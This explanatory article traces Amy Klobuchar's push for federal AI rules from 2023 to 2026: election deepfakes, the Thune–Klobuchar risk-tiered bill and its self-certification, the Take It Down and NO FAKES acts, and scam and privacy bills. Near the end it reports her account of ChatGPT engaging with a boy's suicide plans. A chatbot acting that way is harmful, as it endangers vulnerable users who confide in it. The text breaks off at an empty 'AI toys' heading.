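# Amy Klobuchar on Federal AI Regulation, 2023–2026

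## 2023–2024: why Klobuchar said Congress had to act early

Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota since 2007, has argued since 2023 that Congress should set binding rules for artificial intelligence. She usually calls these rules "guardrails", meaning legal limits and duties on those who build or use AI. She has made the case in hearings, floor speeches and a newspaper op-ed, often alongside a Republican co-sponsor, but Congress has enacted very little of what she proposed. In 2023 and 2024 she mainly argued that Congress had to act early. She said it had left social media alone for too long and risked doing the same with AI just before a presidential election.

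A senator's influence over AI depends heavily on committee seats. The magazine Congressional Digest, in its introduction to Klobuchar (2025), *Artificial Intelligence*, lists hers as Judiciary, Commerce, Rules and Agriculture, the last of which matters little here. The Rules Committee has jurisdiction over federal election and campaign-finance law. Klobuchar chaired it in 2023 and 2024, so she could call hearings on AI in elections and put her own bills to a committee vote. She lost the chair when Republicans took the Senate majority in January 2025. On Judiciary, she led the antitrust subcommittee and sat on the privacy and technology subcommittee, which questioned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. Commerce handles general technology bills, including the AI framework that she and the Republican John Thune introduced in November 2023.

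A bill can stall at many points. After a senator introduces it, it goes to the committee responsible for the subject, and most bills get no further. If the chair schedules a markup, the members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full Senate's calendar. The majority leader largely decides which bills on the calendar reach the floor, and ending debate on a contested bill normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. A sponsor can try to skip these steps by asking for unanimous consent, but any senator can refuse. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

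In September 2023, Klobuchar introduced a bill against deepfakes of federal candidates (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for the real person). Her committee, Rules, approved it in May 2024. On 31 July 2024, she asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass it, but Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2024). The bill went no further in that Congress.

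### The comparison with social media

Before Klobuchar turned to AI, she had tried and failed to pass a bill regulating online platforms. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which she introduced in October 2021, targeted "self-preferencing". Senator Amy Klobuchar's office (2021) gave the example of a company that puts its own products at the top of its own dominant search engine. According to The Washington Times (2023), Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, declined to give the bill a floor vote in 2022. At an antitrust hearing on 7 March 2023, Klobuchar said the previous Congress had held more than 150 hearings on technology with almost nothing to show for them. She listed its failures on privacy, children's protection and platform dominance, ending with "nothing out of the Congress on AI" (The Washington Times, 2023). She blamed the companies' "armies of lobbyists and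 lawyers".

She applied the lesson to AI most directly on 25 July 2023, in a short opening statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official hearing record. She said that without early action, Congress could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". Her example was Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress had acted "for maybe good reasons at the time and then didn't do anything", she said, and she listed what followed: children who found fentanyl online or saw things they shouldn't, lost privacy, and small businesses pushed down the search results. She was therefore criticizing Congress's failure to revisit a law as much as its slowness to pass one.

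Other senators made the same comparison. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had made it minutes earlier. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had made it on 16 May at the hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, where he said Congress could not afford to be as late with generative AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Klobuchar kept returning to the platforms afterwards. At a January 2024 hearing, she told the heads of Meta, X, Snap, TikTok and Discord that after 28 years her patience had run out, as TheWrap reported in *Amy Klobuchar Rakes Tech CEOs Over Lack of Child Protections*. In early 2025, after an airliner flipped over in Toronto, she pointed out that Congress had managed to write safety rules for other industries, according to remarks carried by Capitol Releases. By 13 May 2026, she had given up on passing many of the individual laws she wanted and favored repealing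 Section 230 "or at least reforming it", according to *Klobuchar Opening Remarks on Protecting Kids Online*, from her Senate office.

She was mostly right about how little Congress had passed. It had no general privacy law in 2023, and in early 2025 she was still asking for federal rules on personal data. The antitrust bill never got its floor vote. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design their products to prevent and mitigate harm to minors, passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 but stalled in the House. It was still not law when she called for it again in May 2026. The Kids Off Social Media Act cleared the Commerce Committee in February 2025 but then remained off the Senate calendar, Medill on the Hill reported. "Nothing" was still a slight exaggeration, because Congress removed the Section 230 shield for sites that facilitate sex trafficking in 2018, and in 2025 it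 passed the Take It Down Act, Klobuchar's bill with the Republican Ted Cruz on intimate images published without the subject's consent.

Whether early rules would have prevented the harms is a much harder question, and the hearings produced little evidence on it. Social media and AI also differ. At the May 2023 hearing, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus distinguished reproducing content, as a platform does with a user's post, from generating it, as a chatbot does. Altman said there that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. If that position holds, AI companies start without the legal protection that Klobuchar blamed for much of the trouble. Courts have also acted without Congress. In 2026, juries in California and New Mexico held Meta liable for harm to children, and the California jury also held Google liable (Lennett, 2026, *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts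 to Press the Case for KOSA*). Klobuchar welcomed the verdicts but said they "cannot be an excuse for complacency". She has a point, since a verdict comes only after someone has been harmed.

Another worry was that Congress would be acting before it understood AI well enough. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought the Senate was not nearly ready to write an AI bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a hearing on 12 September 2023. He preferred small steps, starting with a rule that people must know when a machine is talking to them. Klobuchar's approach was similar in practice, since most of what she pushed for in these two years was narrow.

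The comparison with social media is weakest on the companies themselves. On *Meet the Press* in January 2023, Klobuchar said people should stop pretending the platforms are "some little company in a garage" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). Lawmakers could perhaps have regulated social media while its companies were still small, but Google, Microsoft and Meta were already among AI's main developers and backers and already had lobbyists. For Klobuchar this was a reason to revive the antitrust bill. She told Axios on 28 November 2023 that AI makes self-preferencing worse, because it is harder to tell whose product the system is promoting. She was also hopeful about the politics, seeing "some legit meeting of the minds" with the industry this time. But two years later, her New York Times op-ed *State A.I. Laws Keep Us Safe. Trump’s Next Move Could Upend That* described tech leaders as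 divided at best and at worst "actively lobbying" against rules.

### Why elections came first

On 27 September 2023 Klobuchar chaired a hearing on AI and elections and said that this was the AI risk that could not wait. The Senate Rules Committee's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023) records her reasons. One was that a presidential election was 13 months away, and a law passed afterwards would be too late for it. She also thought that voters cannot make a decision if they cannot tell whether they are hearing a candidate or a fake, which she called "untenable in a democracy". Her examples were a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that people from the opposing party should not vote, which nearly 200,000 users saw in a week, and a fabricated image of Donald Trump hugging the government scientist Anthony Fauci. She chose one victim from each party, and her main bill already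 had co-sponsors from both.

She also worried about voting itself. She had asked ChatGPT for a tweet advising voters about lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it directed them to a nonexistent polling place at 1234 Elm Street.

Klobuchar proposed to ban the worst deepfakes, require disclaimers on other AI-made ads, and clarify the power of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, to act against deceptive AI-made ads. The ban would let candidates sue and would require the deepfake to be removed. None of these measures would have addressed the Elm Street error, which was unintentional and came from a chatbot rather than an ad.

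A year later, Klobuchar was still asking Congress to act. According to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* entry for 24 September 2024, she told the Senate that it was "kind of a hair-on-fire moment" for democracy, with fewer than 45 days left before the election. She also argued that rules protect the benefits of AI as well as the public, because without them "we are going to lose the positive for the negative". A fake recording of Kamala Harris's voice had reached more than 130 million views in four days that July, and US intelligence agencies were warning about Russia, China and Iran. She also cited the robocall that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters to stay home, but she understated its relevance by wrongly saying that a magician had done the voice without AI. The magician had used AI voice-cloning software.

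These cases show how widely a fake can spread, but not that one changed anyone's vote. The critics at the hearing based much of their argument on that lack of evidence.

### The free-speech objection

Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, told the September 2023 hearing that the First Amendment protects even false political speech, and protects it most strongly during a campaign. A law restricting it must serve a compelling interest, be narrow, and use the least restrictive means available. Cohn thought a ban on AI fakes would fail all three tests. He saw no sign that deepfakes mislead voters more than older tricks do, and he said that a law aimed at AI would miss the same deception done with ordinary editing software and that opponents could answer a fake with the truth. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, said that phone cameras,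 editing tools and translation software all use AI, so a rule requiring disclaimers could put them on nearly every ad. Cohn said disclosures would mean nothing if everything carried one.

The senators and witnesses cited evidence on different questions about deepfakes. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, cited a study in which 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible. Cohn cited another that found them no more persuasive than other doctored media. Both findings can be true, since viewers may find other doctored media just as convincing.

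Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, gave the best answer on the law. There is "no countervailing First Amendment right to intentionally defraud voters", he said, so a narrow ban would be on firm legal ground. He read existing law as already barring a candidate from fabricating an opponent's words, but not an outside group or a private person, and that gap needed filling. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, answered the complaint about singling out AI by saying that the law already treats some weapons and some killings differently because the potential harm is so much greater.

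Klobuchar herself responded mostly through how the bills were written. The ban exempts parody, satire and news reporting. The disclaimer bill exempts cropping, resizing, color editing and other immaterial changes, which addresses much of Chilson's objection. The exemptions did not persuade Fischer, who in July 2024 called the ban "overly broad" and said its vague terms would chill protected speech. Klobuchar answered that Hawley, the lead Republican sponsor, would never have backed a radical bill and that lawyers from both parties had drafted it to be "narrowly tailored".

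That argument is about who supports the bill, which would not be enough for a court. In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds, in a suit by the maker of the Harris video. The law was separate from Klobuchar's bill, but the dispute was partly over mandatory labels on satire. In her September speech, she had cited the Harris video as arguable satire that should be labeled throughout.

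Klobuchar and the witnesses agreed on more than the dispute suggests. When she asked all five whether AI posed at least some risk to voters and whether there should be guardrails, they nodded both times. Cohn said the government's interest is strongest against lies about where and how to vote. So the critics were most open to a law against falsehoods like the Elm Street one, at least when someone spreads them on purpose, but Klobuchar's proposals did the least about that problem.

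### OpenAI's board and the Senate roadmap

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within five days. Klobuchar was one of the few lawmakers to comment. At an Axios event on 28 November, she argued that the episode showed outside rules are necessary because "you never know at what moment who's going to be in charge". Unlike her argument about social media, this one applies even to companies that behave well, because a company's promises last only as long as the people who made them stay in charge. She did not say which rule would have helped that week, and her election, antitrust and journalism bills did not address how an AI company governs itself.

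She also said that election legislation was the one thing Congress had "better get done soon". In September 2023 she hoped to pass some of it by the end of that year. In November the plan was early 2024, and by September 2024 the target was the end of 2024.

In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy after months of private forums with experts. In a statement from her office, Klobuchar praised it and named her own priorities, each already covered by a bill: safeguarding elections, supporting journalism, bringing transparency and accountability to high-risk uses outside defense, and protecting people's voices and likenesses from copying.

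The Rules Committee approved three election bills the same day, but the only one to win votes from the committee's Republicans would create voluntary guidelines for election offices, as Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported. Congress enacted none of the three before the 2024 election. But by Klobuchar's count, 18 states had laws on political deepfakes in July 2024, and 28 had them by her December 2025 op-ed.

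The journalism bill would let news organizations bargain jointly with dominant platforms over pay for their content. Klobuchar pressed Altman on this in May 2023, saying that local papers need to "be compensated for their content and not have it stolen". He offered to help local news but did not commit to payment. The journalism bill has not become law, and the Thune bill on high-risk uses had not become law by the end of 2025. The NO FAKES Act, on voice and likeness, was a discussion draft in 2023, was reintroduced in April 2025, and was still pending that December.

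The Take It Down Act comes closest to a success. According to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office, the law criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. It covers only this one especially cruel use of a person's likeness. In her op-ed, Klobuchar called it the most serious federal AI protection so far and said that the other proposals were "just concepts and bills, not laws". In September 2026, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick path to doing so. Later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterms was a weak one about electricity bills.

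## The 2023 Thune–Klobuchar bill: transparency and duties scaled to risk

On 15 November 2023, Thune, Klobuchar and four other members of the Commerce Committee introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (AIRIA). The bill is the most detailed statement of the rules Klobuchar wanted, and it covered AI in many parts of the economy, whereas her election bills dealt with one kind of content. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* reported that she summed up the bill's principle at a hearing in June 2024 by saying that "different levels of regulation are appropriate for different uses of AI". Under this risk-based approach, uses of AI that could do more harm face stricter rules.

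The Commerce Committee rewrote AIRIA before sending it to the full Senate, closing some gaps and opening others. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) contains both the text introduced in 2023 and the amended text of 2024.

### Which systems and companies the bill covered

The lower tier covered high-impact AI systems, which make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The committee added government services to this list. The upper tier, critical-impact AI systems, covered decisions about collecting biometric data (such as face scans) without consent, directly running critical infrastructure, and criminal justice. The committee removed space-based infrastructure from this tier and listed the kinds of critical infrastructure that count, including energy, transportation,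 communications and water. Both tiers excluded systems deployed solely for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

A system that made such a decision fell into a tier only if it also threatened safety or rights, a test the committee changed substantially. In 2023 the system had to pose a "significant risk", defined as a combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, objected in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) that this would exclude many of the worst dangers, since a failure of critical infrastructure could be catastrophic but unlikely. The 2024 text addressed this objection by requiring either severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm.

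The 2023 text covered systems that posed a significant risk to rights, but the committee's 2024 text covered only systems that violate them. Under a literal reading of the 2024 text, a company whose system endangered nobody's safety would have to report to the government only if the system was already breaking the law, which few companies would admit.

Most duties fell on the deployer, the organization that uses or operates a system for itself or for others. The developer, which builds the underlying model, mainly had to give the deployer the information it needed to comply: what data the model was trained on, how it is built, its known risks, and which uses the developer permits or prohibits. Under the 2023 definitions, a company that both built and operated a system counted only as a deployer, but the 2024 text gave such a company both sets of duties. The 2024 text also exempted a customer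 who buys a system from a deployer, as long as the deployer files the paperwork and the customer does not substantially modify the system.

### What companies would have owed

The lightest duty required internet platforms that used generative AI to create content to tell users so, clearly and before they saw any of it. The 2023 version applied to websites and apps generally, including search engines, with exemptions for small companies and nonprofit research. The 2024 version applied only to platforms that are mainly forums for users' own content, such as social networks. It added small forums but apparently no longer covered search engines and chatbots, two of the places where people are most likely to encounter AI-written text.

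Deployers of high-impact systems would have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before launch, every year afterwards, and whenever they changed the system's purpose or the type of data it used. The 2023 text required a description of the system, including its inputs and the tests done before launch. The 2024 text focused more on the company's overall risk management, and a company would have counted as compliant if it already followed a federal agency's applicable rules or guidance on risk management. The reports would have informed the government much more than the public, because neither version required Commerce to publish them. Companies could also leave out trade secrets and confidential business information.

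Private deployers of critical-impact systems had to carry out a risk assessment at least 30 days before release and update it at least every two years. The assessment had to explain, with documented testing, what the system can do, what it is for, and how the company measures and controls its risks. But the company had 90 days after finishing the assessment to report it, so Commerce might not receive the report until two months after release. Both versions barred Commerce from blocking a release because of the report's contents.

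Deployers of critical-impact systems would later have to meet testing standards as well. A committee of up to 15 people from industry, universities and nonprofits would advise Commerce, which would draw up a three-year plan and then issue the standards after public comment. Each company would certify to Commerce that its own system complied, and could not issue a certificate that reasonable care would have shown to be materially false. If it later found a failure, it would have to notify Commerce, fix the problem and send a report within 10 days of the notification.

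The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Commerce Department that has no power to regulate companies, would research ways to label AI-made content and detect abnormal behavior in AI systems. It would also advise other agencies on overseeing high-impact uses of AI in their own fields. Under the 2023 text, an agency could refuse the advice if it gave reasons. The firmer 2024 text required 14 named departments to write their own oversight plans within two years, following NIST's guidelines.

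Commerce had to notify a violator and order a remedy before imposing penalties. The company then had 15 days to comply if the violation involved notices or transparency reports. After that, Commerce could fine a deployer up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. The committee changed the second figure to twice the value of the AI product, which could be far more. Commerce could also ban a company from deploying a system, but only for an intentional violation.

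### A résumé screener, a power grid and a film recommender

Suppose a software company runs a tool that rejects job applicants before any person reads their résumés. Because the tool decides who gets access to employment, it belongs in the high-impact tier if it also meets the test on safety or rights. The company would then have to submit a transparency report before launch and every year afterwards, but it would not need certification. Under the 2024 text, an employer that bought the tool and left it unmodified would have no obligations. The applicant would get no explanation of the rejection and no new right to sue.

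It is less certain whether the tool meets the test. A résumé screener rarely endangers anyone's safety, so its place in the tier depends on how it affects people's rights. The 2023 text mentioned only constitutional rights, which mostly protect people from the government, so a private employer could have argued that a biased tool did not threaten those rights. The committee added rights under federal law, which prohibits job discrimination. But the screener now had to violate those rights to qualify, so a company that believed its screener was fair could have decided that it did not have to submit a report.

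A private utility that lets an AI system control part of its power grid is a much clearer case, because energy is on the list of critical infrastructure and a blackout can kill people. The utility would have to complete a risk assessment before switching the system on and update it at least every two years. Once Commerce had issued standards, the utility would also have to certify that the system met them. A city-owned utility would probably have none of these duties, because they applied only to nongovernmental organizations.

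A film recommender falls in neither tier, because it makes none of the decisions the bill lists. It also picks existing films instead of generating content, so the streaming service would not have to notify its users. Thune used the same example in a speech printed in the Congressional Record for 28 November 2023, complaining that President Biden's recent executive order on AI reached even "the algorithms that recommend our next movie on Netflix".

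### Why the sponsors chose self-certification

The main alternative was licensing, under which a company needs government approval before it may release a system. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reports that two members of the Judiciary Committee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime for AI developers in September 2023. Thune's office had already rejected the idea that summer, telling Axios that self-certification would cause fewer government bottlenecks and allow more innovation (*Thune readies AI certification bill*, 2023). Thune's draft at that time also required self-certification for high-impact systems, but the version introduced in November required only reports on them.

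MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, attributed the argument about bottlenecks to both senators, but Klobuchar gave other reasons in her statements about the bill. She told Politico that Congress "just can't wait" to set guidelines for AI that sets credit ratings or otherwise affects people's lives (*Top GOP senator teams up with key Dem on 'light-touch' AI bill*). When the senators introduced the bill, she said that "our laws need to keep up" and called the bill "one important step of many necessary" (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, 2023). She wanted safeguards for the riskiest uses, such as critical infrastructure, and more transparency for policymakers and consumers.

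Thune, who wanted to limit government, told Politico that the bill would be a "good marker" against the "heavy-handed" rules he expected from Schumer. In his November speech, he called the light-touch American approach to internet regulation "a good model to follow" for AI. He also warned in *Rules of the Road for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that heavy rules could let China get ahead. Klobuchar, by contrast, had spent that year arguing that Congress had left the internet companies alone for far too long.

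Thune and Klobuchar agreed on the bill's text but disagreed about the history behind it. Thune saw the bill as a way to head off stricter rules, while Klobuchar saw it as a first step. This probably explains why she accepted self-certification, since a licensing bill would have been unlikely to attract Thune or Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who praised AIRIA as "light-touch".

### Praise, and the problem of companies certifying themselves

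Much of the early praise came from industry and the political right. An IBM policy executive told Politico that the bill struck "a very moderate balance" between a hands-off approach and licensing. The conservative Heritage Foundation praised Thune for putting transparency first in high-risk settings while "leaving room for innovation". R Street, a free-market think tank, saw AIRIA as the basis for a workable compromise, largely because it built on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

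Even so, the R Street Institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* warned that the bill would add paperwork and said it was unclear who would have to comply for open-source systems, which many people modify. R Street also worried that Commerce might keep adding certification requirements until they amounted to a licensing system for AI. It noted that the bill did not address preemption, so state AI laws would have stayed in force alongside it.

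The Future of Life Institute made the opposite complaint, that companies would be "grading their own homework", though it called AIRIA the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress. A company that profits from a system has a reason to judge its own tests leniently, and nobody outside the company would check the results. The institute pointed out that the country does not rely on self-certification for airplane safety. It argued that if Commerce could develop testing standards in three years, it could also develop an independent way to verify compliance in that time.

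Cars are a closer comparison than airplanes. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and need no approval before selling them. AIRIA shared some wording with the federal car-safety law, including its requirement that standards be "practicable" and "stated in objective terms". But the federal car-safety agency also buys and tests cars and can order recalls. Self-certification works tolerably well when companies expect someone to check, and AIRIA gave them little reason to expect it.

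The committee partly fixed this. The 2024 text gave Commerce explicit power to investigate and required the department's certification plan to include a way to determine compliance. The committee approved a separate bill on standards for outside evaluators of AI systems on the same day it approved AIRIA, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). But AIRIA itself still did not require an independent audit.

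The institute's criticism of the penalties is also fairly sound. It calculated that $300,000 was 0.00014 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue. It also argued that companies have little reason to pay for compliance early if they can avoid a fine by complying after they are caught. The committee's larger product-based fine helps with the small size of the penalty but not with the incentive to wait.

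### The gap for general-purpose models

Sorting systems by use has a deeper limitation. It works well for a résumé screener, whose purpose is known in advance, but a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose. If a company released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the model could fall outside both tiers because it would not be deciding on anyone's job or loan or running a power grid. It might enter a tier later, when someone deployed it for a listed use, but the assessment would then be about that use.

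The Future of Life Institute wanted the critical-impact tier to include every general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, but the committee did not adopt this. Its choice is defensible because rules based on capability would also burden harmless uses of a powerful model, and Thune wanted a narrow bill. As a result, AIRIA mostly addressed AI making bad decisions in sensitive jobs. It offered little protection against catastrophic misuse and lacked the general duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) that appeared in a 2026 draft.

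### From committee approval to the end of the Congress

At the June 2024 hearing, Klobuchar said she was urging her Commerce colleagues to take up the bill (R Street Institute, *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth*). The committee approved the amended version by voice vote on 31 July (Senate Commerce Committee, *Executive Session*, 2024). Fischer blocked Klobuchar's deepfake bill the same day. Thune called on Schumer to hold a floor vote "as soon as possible" (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024).

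Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, did not report the bill to the full Senate until 18 December. It went onto the calendar that day, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. The Senate never voted on it, and it died when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

Axios reported in December that Ted Cruz, the incoming Commerce chair, and a few other Republicans had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Its main example was a Cantwell bill on AI safety research and standards, not AIRIA, so the late date may have hurt AIRIA more than any opposition did. Thune became majority leader in January 2025 and gained the control over the floor that he had asked Schumer to use. In May 2025 Klobuchar's office was still citing AIRIA as a way to create "baseline accountability" for AI in high-risk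 areas.

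## 2025 to early 2026: innovation, consumer harms and state laws

In January 2025, Ted Cruz of Texas became chair of the Commerce Committee, which had approved AIRIA the previous summer. Cruz thought regulation was one of the main threats to American AI. On 8 May 2025 he held a hearing on staying ahead of China, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud-computing company CoreWeave. At the hearing, Klobuchar argued that rules would help the industry.

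### Would rules help or hinder innovation?

Klobuchar began with AI's benefits, such as research into rare diseases at Minnesota's Mayo Clinic. She then quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had found it "literally unknowable whether this technology is leading us to heaven or hell". She wanted "some rules of the road" so that AI would not "get stymied or set backward because of scams" or other misuse, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). She added that Americans need to be able to trust a model's answers. She seems to have reasoned that misuse and errors make people distrust AI, and that distrust slows its adoption.

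She asked Altman whether a risk-based approach was the best way to set guardrails without stifling innovation, and he said it made "a lot of sense". Smith agreed that consumers need to learn how to use AI safely; AIRIA would have made the Commerce Department responsible for teaching them. When she asked Altman which standards or metrics OpenAI uses to check its models' answers, he named none. He said that false answers were becoming much rarer and that ChatGPT now cites sources.

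Altman also said that OpenAI had worried about the effect of these errors, but that users had learned when to rely on ChatGPT. More than 500 million people were using it each week. People had adopted AI very quickly with almost no federal rules, which counts against Klobuchar's argument. Her argument is more convincing for medicine or power grids, where one bad failure could deter buyers and voters for years, but she offered no evidence that this was happening.

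Cruz wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the early internet. He praised the deregulation of 1996 and a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he said kept state laws from breaking up the market. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50 percent larger. But he credited that gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, and shale has nothing to do with internet rules. The moratorium is also a weak precedent for stopping state safety laws, since it was about taxes.

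After Klobuchar's turn, Cruz said that "standards is often code word for regulations" and asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, called this a "notable shift in posture" for some industry leaders. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that he did not think anybody on his side was proposing prior approval. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no.

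Schatz's reply applies to AIRIA, which relied on self-certification rather than licensing. The real disagreement between Klobuchar and Cruz was therefore about lighter duties. Cruz's opening statement also attacked audits, risk assessments, certifications and government guidance documents, which he called "seemingly something out of Orwell". According to an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he now appeared to oppose all such measures, including the certification in AIRIA.

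Cruz set out his alternative at another hearing on 10 September 2025, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies request two-year waivers from federal regulations if they agreed to reduce risks to health and consumers. Other laws would still apply: "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." Relying on those laws works fairly well for fraud, where the victim usually finds out and the offense is familiar, but badly for someone who loses a job or a loan to a biased system and never learns why. Klobuchar wanted companies to look for such problems before launch.

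The White House's position was less clear. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same hearing that rules should be specific to each use and sector, because medical devices and self-driving cars need different ones. This was close to Klobuchar's risk-based principle, but he wanted existing agencies to apply it and opposed a single AI law. When she asked him to work with her and Thune on their bill, he said he was happy to but committed to very little.

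### The Take It Down Act

Klobuchar and Cruz could work together when the harm was specific, as with their Take It Down Act. In 2024 the Democrat Cory Booker blocked Cruz's request to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*. Both chambers passed it by the end of April 2025, with the First Lady's support, and Trump signed it in May. Klobuchar told the May hearing that more than 20 young people had died by suicide in one year over intimate images.

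The act's criminal penalties fit Cruz's preference for targeting bad conduct. But he accepted its removal rule for platforms, so he was willing to impose a binding duty on technology companies when it was narrow and the victims were sympathetic. Klobuchar's other consumer proposals made less progress.

### Copied voices and likenesses

The NO FAKES Act would extend protection beyond intimate images to any unauthorized AI copy of a person's voice or likeness. Klobuchar raised it in a second round of questions in May. According to a transcript from her Senate office, she described a fake Al Roker promoting a cure for high blood pressure and said Sony Music had worked with platforms to remove more than 75,000 songs with deepfaked voices. Smith said some uses should probably be unlawful. Altman thought it would be impossible to stop people from making fakes because anyone can run freely available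 models, but he thought guardrails on mass distribution were possible. Klobuchar insisted on enforcement or damages because otherwise "there's just not going to be any consequences".

In the summer of 2025, someone used footage of Klobuchar from a 30 July Senate privacy hearing to create a fake video in which she made vulgar remarks about a jeans advertisement. Klobuchar wrote in *What I Didn’t Say About Sydney Sweeney* that TikTok removed the video and Meta labeled it as AI-made. She could not get X, where it had more than a million views, to do either. X suggested that she try to get a note from other users.

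Her case is also difficult for her own bill, because NO FAKES makes exceptions for speech protected by the First Amendment, and X users could have defended an absurd video of a politician as satire. Klobuchar seemed to recognize the problem in September, when she told Kratsios that platforms should label parody as digitally altered and remove only what the Constitution allows.

NO FAKES has not become law. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, an announcement from Marsha Blackburn's Senate office. ArcaMax reported that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work if they made no good-faith effort to remove fakes, and that the bill still raised First Amendment concerns. On 30 September Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow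 Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Scams

On 16 December 2025, Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would ban the use of AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Klobuchar said it would help take on scammers "who use AI to copy someone’s voice or image", especially to cheat older people and children. The bill would also update older laws on telemarketing and communications and, FedScoop reported, create an advisory committee to coordinate federal agencies.

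Shelley Moore Capito's Senate office said that Americans lost nearly $2 billion in 2024 to scams that began with calls, texts and emails, but that figure isn't limited to scams that used AI. Fraud is already a crime, whether or not it involves a cloned voice. Better coordination might help more than the bill's new ban, since many scammers are hard to find or live abroad. Cruz had listed AI scams against older people among his priorities in September, so the bill could plausibly have passed his committee. But it was still in committee in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*.

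### Personal data

Klobuchar told the July 2025 privacy hearing that "data is both the gasoline and the engine for AI models", so demand for it was soaring. In *Klobuchar Opening Remarks on Protecting Online Data*, from Amy Klobuchar's Senate office, she called for guardrails to ensure that companies source data responsibly and use it for legitimate purposes. Her model was a 2024 privacy bill she had worked on with Maria Cantwell and the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have limited companies to collecting the information they needed to provide a service, required consent before they shared it, and let people see, correct and delete it.

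Her main evidence was Meta's advertising revenue. She said the company earned $68 from an American's data in one quarter but only $23 from a European user's, because Europeans have comprehensive privacy protection. Some of that difference probably reflects richer advertisers rather than weaker laws. The 2024 bill would also have only partly addressed AI, because deleting a record from a company's database is fairly simple, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

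### Chatbots and young people

At the September hearing, Klobuchar said that whistleblowers had told senators the day before that Meta suppressed and deleted safety research, including research on young users. She asked Kratsios to work with her on harm from AI chatbots. He said he would like to, then talked about teaching children how AI works and where it fails. Those lessons may help a child doing homework, but they are a poor way to protect a child in crisis from a chatbot that responds badly.

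In her December op-ed, she wrote about a boy who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. By her account, the chatbot suggested that he seek help but also engaged with his plans. She called this a tragic consequence of "the lack of enforceable safety standards", but she did not name a chatbot bill or say what the standards should require, either in the op-ed or at the September hearing. ArcaMax reported that in June 2026 the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about online platforms, had 73 Senate co-sponsors but had not received a committee vote.

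### AI toys

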